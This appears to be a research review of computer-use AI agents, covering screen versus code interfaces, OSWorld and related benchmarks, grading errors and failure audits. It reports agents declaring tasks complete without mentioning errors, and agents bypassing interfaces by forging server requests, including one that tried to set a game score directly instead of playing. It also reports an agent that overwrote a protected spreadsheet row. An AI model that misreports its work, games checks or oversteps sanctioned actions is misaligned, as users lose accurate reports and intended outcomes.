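All scores run from 0 to 100, but each row measures success differently, so only the two scores within a row are comparable. They never differ by more than four points. Marking parts of objects in 3D scans was hard with either interface, so the difficulty came from the task rather than the clicking.

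Aggarwal and Welleck add that the gap between screen-only and API-assisted agents has narrowed with successive Claude models. They also cite a benchmark from the AI company NeoCognition in which the strongest agents did as well or better through the screen. This suggests that older comparisons overstate the disadvantage of using a screen today. But Aggarwal and Welleck designed their own screens for these tasks, with controls for the operations the agent needed, while a commercial booking site also has advertisements, pop-ups and controls for things the user doesn't want.

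All these experiments need tasks that an agent can do through either interface, and such tasks may not be typical. *OpenComputer* dropped applications that an agent couldn't sensibly use from a terminal, and Zhou and colleagues removed tasks that had no real counterpart in one of the two conditions. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that many important applications have incomplete or inaccessible APIs, which is one of the main reasons for building agents that use screens. A matched experiment can't include a rail company that sells tickets only through its website. If that site is also older and messier than most, the experiments leave out the kind of screen that would give an agent trouble.

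### Office work in a browser

The most recent comparison tests much stronger models. The testing firm Artificial Analysis set out to build a difficult benchmark of office work, but the best models did so well that the firm published its findings instead, in *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (8 December 2026).

In each of the 52 main tasks, the model receives a short brief and some files to edit in the web versions of Excel, Word or PowerPoint. It sees the documents only as screenshots, with no accessibility tree and no direct access to the files. The page source wouldn't help much anyway, because the web version of Excel draws its grid of cells as a picture. Most tasks allow 120 turns, and each has a two-hour time limit. A fixed program that uses no AI model then checks the saved files item by item.

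At their highest effort settings, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Opus 5.5 all scored 98%, and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 97%. These are partial scores, so a model could get 98% without completing 98% of the tasks perfectly. Artificial Analysis tried to make the tasks harder, for example by removing shortcuts and by adding more of whatever had caused failures. None of these changes produced fair tasks that separated the best models by their ability to use a browser.

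Most of the lost points come from two tasks, Memorial Cards and Music Charts, in which the model has to follow a drawn line. These tasks account for all of Opus's lost points, over 90% of Astra's, and over 80% of Terra's and Sol's. On the other 50 tasks, Opus scored 100%, Astra 99.9%, Terra 99.6% and Sol 99.5%. If Opus scored 98% overall, it must have averaged only about 48% on the two line-following tasks.

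Artificial Analysis examined the points lost by seven models and found that misreading the screen caused between 48% and 100% of each model's losses. Terra, Opus, Sol, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon lost no points to errors in clicking, typing or saving. For Terra and three weaker models, between 29% and 54% of the losses were on items that the model got wrong on every attempt, so running the task again wouldn't recover those points.

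Reading is part of using a screen, so these errors fit the narrow explanation quite well. A developer could train a model to follow lines or read small numbers without making it better at planning. The missing skill has changed since SeeAct, when GPT-4V often picked a target but couldn't click on it. The models of late 2026 can click on the right cell but sometimes enter the wrong number.

### Replacing the browser with code

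Artificial Analysis then removed the browser. The models received the same briefs and files, along with tools to run code, view an image and finish the task. The top models scored 2 to 3 points higher this way. Some briefs still mentioned actions in the Office interface, such as cutting with Ctrl+X, which put the code runs at a small disadvantage.

The models did so well in the browser that using code could raise their success only a little, to nearly 100%. This fits both explanations, since the narrow one predicts success near 100% with code and the general one predicts a small gain. The browser success is more informative because it shows that current models have enough of whatever these tasks require besides clicking. But these are general-purpose models, so their success doesn't show whether a narrow system could do the same. Excel, Word and PowerPoint are also among the most familiar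 programs in the world, so the agents had little need to discover unfamiliar rules, as they might have to on a new booking site.

Even the extra 2 or 3 points are hard to interpret, because code lets the agent skip reading the screen, a skill it needs in the browser. A program that opens a spreadsheet gets the exact number in each cell and can't mistake a 3 for an 8. Office files also generally store a line as a set of coordinates, so a program may be able to find where the line ends without following it by eye. The higher score with code therefore doesn't show that the agent had trouble operating Excel, since it may have scored higher only because it no longer had to read the screen.

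The same problem arises in reverse when an agent does worse with code. Writing a program to edit a presentation is a separate skill, and a model may be better at clicking through menus. So the difference between the conditions includes both the gain from avoiding the screen and the gain or loss from having to program.

An attempt by Terra cost $0.17 in the browser and about $0.09 with code, and an attempt by Opus cost $2.90 in the browser and $0.94 with code. Using a screen may no longer reduce the quality of office work by much, but it still makes the work two or three times as expensive.

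### Mistakes that the agents didn't report

The prompt told the models to finish when they believed the work was complete. In 400 attempts, a model finished but lost points, and in 349 of these (87%) it reported the work as done without mentioning any limitation. Whether these reports were honest mistakes is a separate question. It matters for the two explanations that the agents had usually either missed the error or not acted on it.

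This is the office study's best evidence for the general explanation, but it is weaker than it looks. An agent that misreads a number once may misread it again when it checks, so the failure to notice a mistake can have the same cause as the mistake. The large share of repeated errors makes this more plausible. A better test would give the agent an independent way to check, such as a second program that reads the saved file, and measure whether the agent uses it.

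### Longer tasks from a bank

Artificial Analysis also built 25 much longer banking tasks, based on a scenario from its *AA-Briefcase v1.1*. In that private evaluation, agents work through business projects that would take several weeks, producing spreadsheets, presentations and memos. The banking tasks have a median of 10 source files and allow 350 to 900 turns, compared with 108 to 170 for the main tasks.

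For Terra, code was about 80% cheaper than the browser here, compared with about 50% on the main tasks. For another model, GPT-6 Luna, it was about 90% cheaper. A short program can read all ten files at once, while an agent in a browser has to open each file and scroll through it one screenshot at a time, and may have to go back when it needs a figure again.

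## Benchmarks of whole tasks, from minutes to hours

Other benchmarks cover many more programs and websites than Office document editing does, and agents' results on them depend heavily on how long the tasks are. The best agents now score higher on two-minute tasks than the people in the original studies did. On tasks that typically take a person more than an hour, no published result shows an agent meeting every requirement on 50% of the tasks.

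### Short tasks and how researchers grade them

The best-known collection of short tasks is OSWorld, which XLANG Lab, a research group at the University of Hong Kong, released in April 2024. Its web page lists 369 tasks, though testers may leave out eight that depend on Google Drive. Each task starts on a computer in a prepared state. For example, a slide deck might be open, with an instruction to duplicate the last two slides. When the agent stops, a script written for that task checks the resulting file, setting or webpage. The agent passes or fails on that result alone, however it got there. About 8% of the tasks are deliberately impossible, and an agent passes those only by reporting that they can't be done.

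Most of the tasks are simple. *OSWorld-Human* (Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang, 2025), a study of how efficiently agents complete them, counts the fewest actions (clicks, text entries and keyboard commands) each task needs. Epoch AI, a research group that reviewed the whole benchmark, reports a median of six based on those counts. Filling the background of an open image with green, for example, takes six actions. Only about 5% of tasks need more than 50, such as marking a set of multiple-choice exams and entering the results in a spreadsheet.

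WebArena is the closest equivalent for websites. Its 812 tasks use replica websites, so a program can compare the agent's answer with a reference or inspect the site afterwards. Online-Mind2Web has 300 tasks on live websites. Nobody outside a company can inspect its order database, so a person or an AI judge has to read the record of each run and decide whether the agent succeeded. Live sites are more realistic, but they change. About 10% of OSWorld's tasks also depend on live data, and Epoch AI describes one that involves finding a cheap hotel on TripAdvisor. The task's grading script looks for elements at exact places in the page's structure, so a redesign would make the task impossible to pass.

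### Why people fail a quarter of the tasks

People completed 72.4% of the tasks on OSWorld and 78.2% on WebArena, which is surprisingly low for tasks that usually take a couple of minutes.

OSWorld's human testers were college students, and Epoch AI suspects that some were learning unfamiliar programs, such as the image editor GIMP, as they went. Epoch AI also blames ambiguous instructions, low motivation and faulty tasks. One instruction is to align "the first textbox" on a slide to the right, which could mean moving the box or the text inside it. Epoch AI's two reviewers disagreed about whether the wording was too ambiguous to be fair. Another task is to show rental cars available from the 10th to the 11th of next month, but the script accepts only noon pickup and return times, which the instruction doesn't mention.

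On WebArena, about half of people's failures came from misreading the request or leaving out part of the answer or task, such as giving a distance when asked for travel time. General intelligence evidently doesn't prevent such mistakes. The human scores therefore don't show how well a careful person could do, and an agent that beats them may be better at guessing what the grading script will accept than at using software.

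### From 12% to 86%

The best model in OSWorld's first experiments completed 12.24% of the tasks. XLANG Lab attributed the failures mainly to poor grounding and not knowing how to operate the programs, which is roughly the narrow explanation.

Scores then rose quickly. Steel.dev, which tracks agents' benchmark results, lists OpenAI's Operator at 32.6%. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) reports 60.76% for the agent CoACT-1. OpenAI's figure for GPT-5.4, reported by the technology news site DevStyleR, is 75.0%, already above the human score. A comparison of newer models by R&D World (2026) lists Claude Opus 4.8 at 83.4%. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official results, lists Claude Fable 5 at 86.0%.

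| Date | Agent or model | Score | Version of OSWorld | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Best model in the first study | 12.24% | Original | XLANG Lab |
| January 2025 | Operator | 32.6% | Original | Steel.dev |
| July 2025 | CoACT-1 | 60.76% | Verified | XLANG Lab |
| Early 2026 | GPT-5.4 | 75.0% | Verified | DevStyleR |
| June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 83.4% | Verified | R&D World |
| August 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 86.0% | Verified | Yutori |

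The test changed between the second and third rows. By July 2025, users had reported about 300 problems, and a team of about ten people spent roughly two months fixing them. Some websites had added CAPTCHAs or changed their layout, and some scripts had rejected correct work. For example, an agent told to double-space two paragraphs could reasonably either change the blank line between them or leave it alone, and both answers should have counted. XLANG Lab mostly changed the scripts rather than the instructions. Accepting more correct answers would have raised an agent's score even if the agent hadn't improved.

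People would presumably also do better on the repaired tasks, but XLANG Lab kept comparing agents with the 72% that people scored in the original study. GPT-5.4's lead of under three points is therefore weak evidence that it had overtaken people, though a lead of 14 points is much stronger evidence.

In the July 2025 results, OpenAI's o3, a general reasoning model, completed at most 23.0% of the tasks on its own, but 53.1% in a system called GTA1 and 56.0% in one called Agent S2.5. These systems add other components around the model, and XLANG Lab notes that they also benefit from more computing power. Still, o3 could evidently plan many tasks that it couldn't carry out alone, so trouble carrying out plans seems to have been holding agents back at the time, as the narrow explanation predicts.

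Scores can't rise much further. Epoch AI found serious errors in about 10% of the tasks, even after the July 2025 repairs. An agent can pass some of these by luck because their scripts are too lenient. For a task that asks the agent to zoom out of a spreadsheet "a little bit", the script accepts any reduction, even one that makes the cells too small to read. The highest score on the full official board in August 2026 was 90.2%, so we can no longer learn much about the best agents from this benchmark.

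Small differences between the top scores also mean little. Fable 5's score comes from a single run, and with 361 tasks the margin of error is about 3.6 points either way. An average of 86% also doesn't show whether the agent fails the same tasks each time, which matters because earlier agents were so erratic on OSWorld.

### How many short tasks need the screen

OSWorld scores are also an uncertain measure of how well agents use graphical interfaces. Epoch AI found that about 15% of the tasks need only a terminal, a window for typed commands. In another 30%, an agent can replace much of the clicking with commands and short Python programs. For example, one task is to fill every blank cell in part of a spreadsheet with the value above it. A person would use the spreadsheet program, but an agent can pass with a few lines of Python because the grading script checks only the finished file.

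Taking away the agent's tools for running code doesn't fully prevent this, because an agent that can click and type can open a terminal on the screen. Epoch AI saw Claude Sonnet 4 download software packages for editing spreadsheets even though its harness included no tools for running code.

This affects old scores much more than new ones. Suppose an agent passed every task in the 45% that need little or no clicking. A total of 60.76% would then require it to pass only about 29% of the remaining tasks, so CoACT-1 could have done well with modest interface skills. A total of 86% would require about 75% of the remaining tasks. Claude Fable 5 must therefore have been good at using the screen, even if it used code wherever it could. (This calculation treats Epoch AI's rounded percentages as exact.)

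### OSWorld 2.0

XLANG Lab and its partners released a much harder successor, *OSWORLD 2.0* (Yuan et al., 2026), in June 2026. Its 108 tasks take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, roughly 48 times the median in the original.

One task is to submit a travel expense claim. The agent has to read the company's guidelines for the account codes, find receipts and tickets in an email account, match them to charges on a bank's website, and copy the employee's details from an earlier report. A new email may arrive midway and change what the claim should contain. If the evidence is inconsistent, the agent should ask the user before submitting.

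OSWorld 2.0 uses long tasks because their parts depend on one another. An agent that copies the wrong employee number from the old report, for instance, will fill in the new claim incorrectly. OS-Marathon, another 2026 benchmark, covers more repetitive long tasks, such as turning a pile of receipts into an expense report. Repetitive tasks mainly require consistency, while the claim task in OSWorld 2.0 also requires the agent to work out how information from different places fits together.

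To make the tasks repeatable, Yuan and colleagues built 31 websites, including email, banking and team chat. They can insert messages while the agent is working. An AI model with a fixed set of facts plays the user and answers any questions the agent asks. Yuan and colleagues also labelled the tasks with ten kinds of challenge, and a task can have several labels.

| Challenge | Tasks | What the agent has to do |
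|---|---|---|
| Cross-source reasoning | 46 | Combine evidence from several places |
| Visual-spatial precision | 45 | Get shapes, positions or layouts exactly right |
| Implicit-state inference | 43 | Work out facts that the instruction leaves out |
| Multi-item state tracking | 43 | Keep many records straight |
| Conflict disambiguation | 39 | Decide between outdated or contradictory information |
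| Multimodal editing | 30 | Edit images, sound, video or 3D models |
| Tutorial following | 22 | Learn a procedure from written guidance |
| Dynamic environment | 10 | Respond to new information that arrives midway |
| Streaming interaction | 6 | Act on a screen that keeps moving |
| Proactive interaction | 6 | Ask the user when something is missing |

At the end of a run, the grader assesses an average of 27 checkpoints per task. The partial score is the average credit for these checkpoints, while binary completion, also called the strict score, counts only tasks where the agent meets all of them. Programs do most of the checking, and an AI model's judgments contribute 11.53% of the total score. Before the release, two people worked through every task from start to finish. This shows that the tasks are possible, but not how often a skilled person would meet every checkpoint in a single attempt.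 People's results on two-minute tasks suggest that the rate could be well below 100%.

### The first results

The best agent, Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest effort setting, completed 20.6% of the tasks and had a partial score of 54.8%. GPT-5.5 completed 13.0% with a partial score of 49.5%. At the time, the best models scored about 80% on the original OSWorld.

Judging by Opus 4.8's average scores, many of its failed runs can't have come close to finishing, though some surely failed only at the last checkpoint. Completed tasks contribute 20.6 points to its partial score, which leaves 34.2 points for the other 79.4% of tasks. It therefore earned only about 43% of the credit on the tasks it failed.

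More effort didn't reliably lead to more completed tasks, either. Claude Sonnet 4.6's partial score rose from 33.9% at medium effort to 41.5% at its highest setting, but it completed one task fewer. GPT-5.5 completed 13% of the tasks whether it had 150, 300 or 500 steps, according to the *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard from Snorkel AI, a data company that helped develop the benchmark. So running out of steps can't explain most of its failures. Claude Opus 4.7 did need more steps, as it completed 4.6% of the tasks with 150 and 13% with 300.

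The extra effort was expensive. Opus 4.8 cost about $72 per task, or roughly $350 per completed task. GPT-5.5 cost about $26 per task, or $196 per completed task.

### What happens as tasks get longer

Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 completed 20–24% of tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes. None of the models Yuan and colleagues plotted completed more than 10% of tasks that take 137 to 163 minutes, and none completed any longer tasks.

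A constant risk of error per minute would produce the same result, so this is weaker support for the general explanation than it seems. With such a risk, an agent that completes 22% of half-hour tasks would complete only about 0.05% of tasks five times as long, so it could score zero on the longest tasks without having any special difficulty with long plans.

Length also doesn't fully explain which tasks are hard. Yuan and colleagues classed a task as hard for agents if five models had an average partial score below 30% on it. 76.3% of the tasks that take people more than two hours were hard, but so were 44.4% of those that take people less than half an hour. Some of the short tasks involve skills that people hardly notice using. In a hotel-booking task, for example, a pop-up advertisement drifts across the page, and its close button has moved by the time the agent's click arrives.

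The pop-up fits the narrow explanation well, since a faster agent could close it without understanding anything new. But only six of the 108 tasks contain this kind of moving screen, so solving that problem completely could add at most 5.6 percentage points to binary completion.

### Hidden information

Yuan and colleagues found that agents did worst when they had to recover or keep track of information that the instruction didn't provide. Their lowest scores were in implicit-state inference, multi-item state tracking, conflict disambiguation and dynamic environments. In one purchasing task, a chat message overrides an earlier rule while the agent is busy with another request, and a later message changes the budget and the list of suppliers. Agents tended to keep following the outdated rule.

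An agent may fail a task before it reaches the labelled challenge, so a low score on tasks with a given label doesn't prove that the challenge caused the failures. The researchers therefore examined runs by three models and recorded whether the agent handled the challenge, failed because of it, or never faced it. This analysis also showed that the models were weak at handling hidden information.

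The differences in score can be small, though. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 both had partial scores of around 45–46% on tasks that change midway, only three or four points below their overall averages. Opus 4.7 did slightly worse on visual precision, at 43.9%, while GPT-5.5 scored 51.2%. So the agents' failures weren't confined to hidden information, and the two models had different weaknesses.

Some of the trouble may have a simpler cause than the general explanation, which centres on inferring unstated facts and revising a plan. Yuan and colleagues observed that agents often kept what they had learned only in their compressed reasoning, where details such as daily allowances disappeared before the agent needed them. A person doing the same job would write the details down. OpenAI has since added an experimental feature to its coding tool, Codex, that lets GPT-6 Astra keep notes and search its earlier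 work. If notes like these prevented most of the losses, the missing ability would have been fairly narrow. Notes would be less help to an agent that never realised a new message had changed its task.

The researchers also estimated how agents divided their effort among activities. Identifying things on the screen took 15.5%, working out how to use tools 13.8%, and checking results 9.8%. Error recovery and repair combined took less than 7% for every model, which the researchers consider a clear opportunity for improvement.

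The small share suggests poor self-correction because these agents failed most of their tasks and so had many mistakes to repair. The same share wouldn't suggest this for an agent that made few mistakes. It is less clear whether the agents overlooked their errors or noticed them and carried on. Yuan and colleagues report cases where agents noticed a problem but didn't change the plan, and more time for checking wouldn't have fixed those cases.

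### Newer scores and changing tests

Agents have improved quickly on the long tasks too, but nearly every new score comes from a different version of the benchmark. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated 1 September, reports a strict score of 41.7% and a partial score of 77.9%, each averaged over five runs. Anthropic used the benchmark's August release with later corrections, some of which it had proposed. OpenAI reports no strict score for GPT-6 Astra, but it reports a partial score of 72.6% on a subset of the August release that works offline.

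The newest figures are for OSWorld 2.1. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page reports a partial score of 89.3% for that model on the benchmark's offline subset. The page also includes GPT-6 Astra, but not the newer GPT-6.2 Astra.

| Model | Binary completion | Partial score | Version | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | 2.0, June | Yuan and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | 2.0, June | Yuan and colleagues |
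| Claude Fable 5 | 36.1% | 72.9% | 2.0, August, corrected | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39.6% | 75.4% | 2.0, August, corrected | Anthropic |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | 77.9% | 2.0, August, corrected | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Not given | 65.7% | 2.0, August, offline | OpenAI |
| Claude Opus 5 | Not given | 70.2% | 2.0, August, offline | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | Not given | 72.6% | 2.0, August, offline | OpenAI |
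| GPT-6 Astra | Not given | 79.5% | 2.1, offline | Anthropic |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Not given | 83.5% | 2.1, offline | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Not given | 87.2% | 2.1, offline | Anthropic |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Not given | 89.3% | 2.1, offline | Anthropic |

The published OSWorld 2.0 results don't show whether Fable 5.1 or GPT-6 Astra is better. Fable 5.1's score in Anthropic's results is five points higher than Astra's in OpenAI's, but Claude Opus 5, which appears in both, also scores five points higher in Anthropic's. Fable 5.1 beats Opus 5 by 2.5 points in Anthropic's results, and Astra beats Opus 5 by 2.4 in OpenAI's. On OSWorld 2.1, where Anthropic lists Fable 5.1 and Astra on the same subset, Fable 5.1 leads by four points.

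Changes to the tests also account for part of the rise over time. Steel.dev lists an earlier partial score of 70.6% for Opus 5, nearly five points below Anthropic's result for the same model on the corrected tasks. GPT-6 Astra scored almost seven points higher on OSWorld 2.1 than on OSWorld 2.0. Snorkel AI lists two results for Opus 5 with the same effort setting and tools, 31.43% and 44.33% of tasks completed, and doesn't identify the release for either. The difference between those two results is bigger than most gaps between competing models.

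Even so, Fable 5.1 beat Fable 5 by 5.6 points in strict completion when Anthropic ran both under the same conditions. Its failures were also less severe than those of earlier models. By the same calculation as before, Fable 5.1 earned about 62% of the credit on the tasks it failed, compared with 43% for Opus 4.8, though some of that difference may come from the corrected grading.

Fable 5.2's strict score could lie within a wide range. It would have completed about 72% of all tasks if it also earned 62% of the credit on those it failed, but fewer than half if it earned 80%. Epoch AI's leaderboard charts binary completion, while Steel.dev's ranks agents by partial score. Binary completion is closer to what matters to a user who wants an expense claim paid, although some missed checkpoints are easy for a person to fix.

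Strict results for the newest models are available on a related benchmark, Agents' Last Exam, which covers long professional tasks. Snorkel AI lists pass rates of 47.5% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 46.9% for Fable 5.2 on version 1.1. These rates are a weaker measure of how well models operate a screen, because agents can also use code and other tools. Yuan and colleagues report that graphical software was the main tool in only 34% of the benchmark's public tasks.

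Agents have also become faster relative to people. In 2025, Abhyankar and colleagues found that agents could take tens of minutes on OSWorld tasks that people finished in a few minutes, partly because the agents called a large model so often to plan and reflect. In OpenAI's simulations of running times on OSWorld 2.0, GPT-6 Astra took about 40 minutes per task, less than half the 1.6 hours that a typical task takes a person.

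### Agents that avoid the interface

A high score on these benchmarks may overstate how well agents can use a screen. In *Computer use is far from solved* (2026), the startup Steelman Labs argues that agents mostly get around the interface instead of operating it, and gives several examples from OSWorld 2.0. In a train-ticket task, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus skipped the booking page and sent the order directly to the website's server. In the hotel task with the moving pop-up, GPT-5.5 read the site's source code, found the address where the page sends reservations, and sent one there.

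Steelman Labs thinks models do this because they lack ordinary skill with a mouse, which is a version of the narrow explanation. It notes that people succeed over 95% of the time on WebGames, a set of small browser challenges that require quick reactions and motor control, while models succeed far less often. It proposes using a separate, fast model to control the pointer and a larger model to plan. The company is developing such a system, so it has a commercial interest in this explanation.

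Yuan and colleagues' data partly support the complaint. GPT-5.5 devoted 78% of its effort to code, direct server requests and file operations. Opus 4.7 spent about 37% on these and the same share on the graphical interface. In 216 runs by the two models, agents bypassed the visible interface in about 33% of tasks and extracted hidden application data in about 14%. Steelman Labs' statement that agents bypassed most tasks goes further than these figures, though the share depends on what counts as a bypass. Editing a file with a Python program might be a legitimate shortcut, while forging a website's request is harder to defend.

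One could reply that users want the ticket and don't care whether the agent clicked through the website to get it. An order sent directly to the server gets them the same ticket if the train, fare and passenger are right. An agent that can reliably send correct requests this way could do many routine web tasks, even if it had trouble using an on-screen calendar.

This reply holds only if the shortcut produces everything the user wanted. In the purchasing task, GPT-5.5 edited the spreadsheet's underlying file directly and overwrote a protected row instead of adding the approved purchases below it. Opus 4.7 relied more on the visible program and preserved the spreadsheet's structure, but it missed an approval, so using the interface didn't guarantee success. In another task, Opus 4.7 tried to set a game's score to 150 by sending the number to the server instead of playing. An agent that orders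 a ticket without opening the booking page could miss a warning about the refund terms. A company's real website may also block requests that a benchmark's replica accepts.

GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, which mostly stuck to one approach, earned no credit in 19% and 31% of their runs, compared with 45% for MiniMax M3, which switched back and forth more. But MiniMax M3 was also a weaker model overall, and Yuan and colleagues had only one run per model and task for this analysis, so it is hard to tell whether sticking to one approach is better. They report the pattern without treating it as evidence that switching causes failure.

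Cost also gives agents a good reason to prefer code even if they can click well, so poor mouse control can't be the whole reason. The best models did almost perfectly on Artificial Analysis's office tasks in the browser, but code was cheaper. Steelman Labs expects skilled clicking to be cheaper than code, and that may be true on an unfamiliar website, where an agent using code first has to work out how the server accepts orders.

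## Audits of failed runs

A benchmark score shows how often an agent fails, but not why. To find the reasons, researchers read the records of failed runs step by step, including the screenshots, the actions and any reasoning the agent wrote down, and assign each failure a cause. In most audits, mistakes like missed clicks account for a minority of the causes, whereas the narrow explanation predicts a majority. The size of that minority depends heavily on how the researchers define and count causes.

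### Failures that were the benchmark's fault

*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) examined 150 publicly released runs with a failing score. Of these, 57 came from OSWorld, 24 from WorkArena (office work in the business software ServiceNow), and 23 each from WebArena, VisualWebArena (web tasks that depend on images) and AssistantBench (questions about the open web).

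Before looking for causes, the auditors checked whether each failing score was correct. They found that 23 scores (15.3%) were incorrect. In 16 of these cases, the agent had done the task but the grading script rejected its work, and in the other 7 the task was impossible. Another five runs were too poorly recorded to judge.

On WebArena, an agent correctly identified the five posts in a forum's top ten that recommended a single book, but the scoring script marked the answer wrong. An OSWorld task required the battery percentage of a virtual machine that had no battery data. Five of the 23 AssistantBench runs failed because of obstacles such as dead search engines and CAPTCHAs. WorkArena had no wrong scores. With so few runs per benchmark, these differences are only a rough guide.

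Errors like these lower an agent's score. Suppose an agent passes 60 of 100 tasks, and its 40 failures contain the same proportions of errors as this sample. Then about 4.3 of the failures were really successes and 1.9 were impossible tasks, so the agent passed 64.3 of 98.1 feasible tasks, or 65.5%. Impossible tasks distort an audit more as agents improve, because every agent fails them. If 3 tasks in 100 are impossible, they make up 7.5% of failures for an agent that scores 60%, but 21% for one that scores 86%.

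Dong and colleagues looked only at failing scores, so they couldn't count undeserved passes, which are a known problem when an AI model does the grading. Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *OSReward*, had people label 1,019 runs and then tested 27 models as graders. The models often passed runs in which the agent had wrongly declared success. On a subset of 284 hard cases, even the best grader was right less than 70% of the time.

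### What went wrong in the other 122 runs

That left 122 genuine failures, which Dong and colleagues sorted by cause.

| Group | Cause | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking and feedback (48 runs, 39.3%) | Repeating an action that has no effect | 36 | 29.5% |
| | Stopping too early | 8 | 6.6% |
| | Missing or faulty check | 4 | 3.3% |
| Planning (43 runs, 35.2%) | Repeating a plan that doesn't work | 20 | 16.4% |
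| | Violating the request | 18 | 14.8% |
| | Relying on a feature that doesn't exist | 5 | 4.1% |
| Execution (17 runs, 13.9%) | Wrong target | 9 | 7.4% |
| | Wrong use of a tool | 6 | 4.9% |
| | Losing information from an earlier step | 2 | 1.6% |
| Other | | 6 | 4.9% |
| Ambiguous | | 8 | 6.6% |

A failed run often contains several mistakes, so Dong and colleagues attributed each failure to the earliest mistake that made the run unsuccessful. Suppose an agent looks for trains that depart before 10 instead of arriving before 10, then clicks the wrong "Select" button, then pays without checking the ticket. Under this rule, the run counts as a planning failure, because the agent would have bought the wrong ticket even if it had clicked the button it intended.

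The rule is harder to apply when the agent could still have fixed the mistake. If it clicks Thursday instead of Friday and never notices, an auditor could blame either the click or the failure to notice. Hu and colleagues, who studied recovery from errors on desktop tasks, blame the earliest action that the agent took while the task was still solvable and never undid. By that definition, the click is at fault. Dong and colleagues' wording leaves more room to blame the failure to notice, which may be one reason they found so few execution errors.

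Their raters also often disagreed about causes. Two AI models, GPT-5.5 and a version of Claude Sonnet, labelled all 150 runs. They disagreed about the score or the cause in 74, and two groups of people reviewed all of those plus 30 others. A standard measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

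The two models agreed 92.7% of the time on whether the failing score was correct. But they would have agreed about 75% of the time by chance, because they called most runs genuine failures, so kappa was 0.71. Their agreement on causes was lower, with a kappa of 0.41, which is usually considered moderate. If chance agreement on causes was 30%, for example, they would have agreed on about 59% of runs.

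The four-point gap between checking and planning therefore means little, but the gap between either and execution is large enough to take more seriously, at least for these runs and definitions.

### How much perfect execution could add

These shares give a rough upper limit on how much better clicking could raise an agent's success rate. If an agent succeeds on a share s of tasks, and execution errors cause a share e of its failures, perfect execution would add at most (1 − s) × e. For an agent that succeeds on 60% of tasks, with e = 13.9%, this is 0.4 × 0.139 = 0.056, or 5.6 percentage points. If the same agent never chose a wrong target, it would gain at most 3 points.

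Even perfect execution would prevent fewer than one in seven failures, whereas the narrow explanation predicts that it would prevent most of them. The actual gain would probably be smaller, since some runs would still fail after their execution errors were fixed.

However, this limit is only as reliable as the 13.9% figure. With 122 runs, sampling error alone means the true share could be from about 9% to 21%, which corresponds to a gain of 3.5 to 8.5 points. How the failures are labeled matters even more. If the 36 runs in which an agent repeated an action that had no effect were counted as execution errors, the share would rise to 53 of 122 and the limit to 17.4 points.

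### Clicking the same button 27 times

In one of those 36 runs, a WorkArena agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times without changing the page, which kept showing "No Results". Dong and colleagues count this kind of repetition as a checking failure if the agent had a workable plan but didn't notice that its action did nothing, and as a planning failure if it couldn't come up with an alternative. The two kinds of failure can look identical in the record, and together they account for 56 of the 122 failures.

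The agent may have failed to see that nothing had changed, which would be a narrow fault of perception. *Desktop-Delta Bench* (Pillai, Nayak and Chen, 2026) tested a related ability by showing models the screen before and after a single action and asking what the action was. The best score for recognising clicks was 0.96 out of 1. Models were worse at ordering three screenshots from a longer session, with a best result of about 65%. A model that can see what a click changed can probably also see that a page looks the same, but the benchmark didn't test this because it left out pairs in which the action had no clear visible effect.

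An agent can't tell from an unchanged screen whether to keep waiting. *GUITester* (2026) describes phone agents that kept pressing an unresponsive control until the system ended the run, because they couldn't distinguish an action that hadn't worked yet from one that never would. Sharper vision wouldn't help, since the screen looks the same in both cases. The agent needs a record of how often it has tried and an estimate of how long a page normally takes to load.

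A fixed rule can supply much of this. In *VLAA-GUI* (2026), the harness compares successive screens and makes the agent switch to another method, such as a keyboard shortcut, if repeating the same action on the same target changes nothing. Some loops come from the agent's tools rather than the model. *Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software* (2026) describes an agent whose screenshot tool closed a drop-down menu before the agent could choose from it, so the agent kept reopening the menu.

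Telling an agent about its mistake often isn't enough for it to recover. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, 23.5% of failures came from ending a run badly, either by stopping too soon or by looping until the steps ran out. When agents took over right after the decisive error and were told what and where it was, they recovered in 86 runs, but only two of those involved this kind of failure.

Noticing that a click did nothing is a narrow skill that a few lines of code can provide, but choosing what to do next can require much more. The WorkArena agent would have had to work out whether it had misspelled its search term, searched the wrong records or left a filter on. Dong and colleagues suggest scanning runs for actions that are repeated while the screen stays the same, though they haven't tested such a detector. Rerunning the 36 tasks with a detector that also interrupts the agent would show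 how many of these failures are easy to fix.

### Why other audits find more missed clicks

Other researchers report much larger shares of errors in clicking or choosing a target.

| Audit | Agents | Causes per run | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues | Mixed, mostly older | One | 7.4% wrong target, 13.9% all execution |
| Hu and colleagues | Six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | One | 19.1% execution |
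| Kodandaram and colleagues | GPT-5 | Several | 24.6% grounding |
| Choi and colleagues, OSWorld | GPT-5.4-mini | Several | 27.5% grounding |
| Choi and colleagues, WebForge | GPT-5.4-mini | Several | 70.0% grounding |

The tasks explain some of the variation. In *Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough*, Choi, Ko and colleagues (2026) used the same model and the same failure categories on two benchmarks. Grounding errors were more than twice as common on WebForge, a set of browser tasks, as on OSWorld. They attribute this to web pages with many small targets close together. On OSWorld's desktop programs, 67.1% of failures involved a command hidden in a menu or behind a shortcut, compared with 8.0% on WebForge. The WebForge figures come from only 50 tasks, of which the agent completed one.

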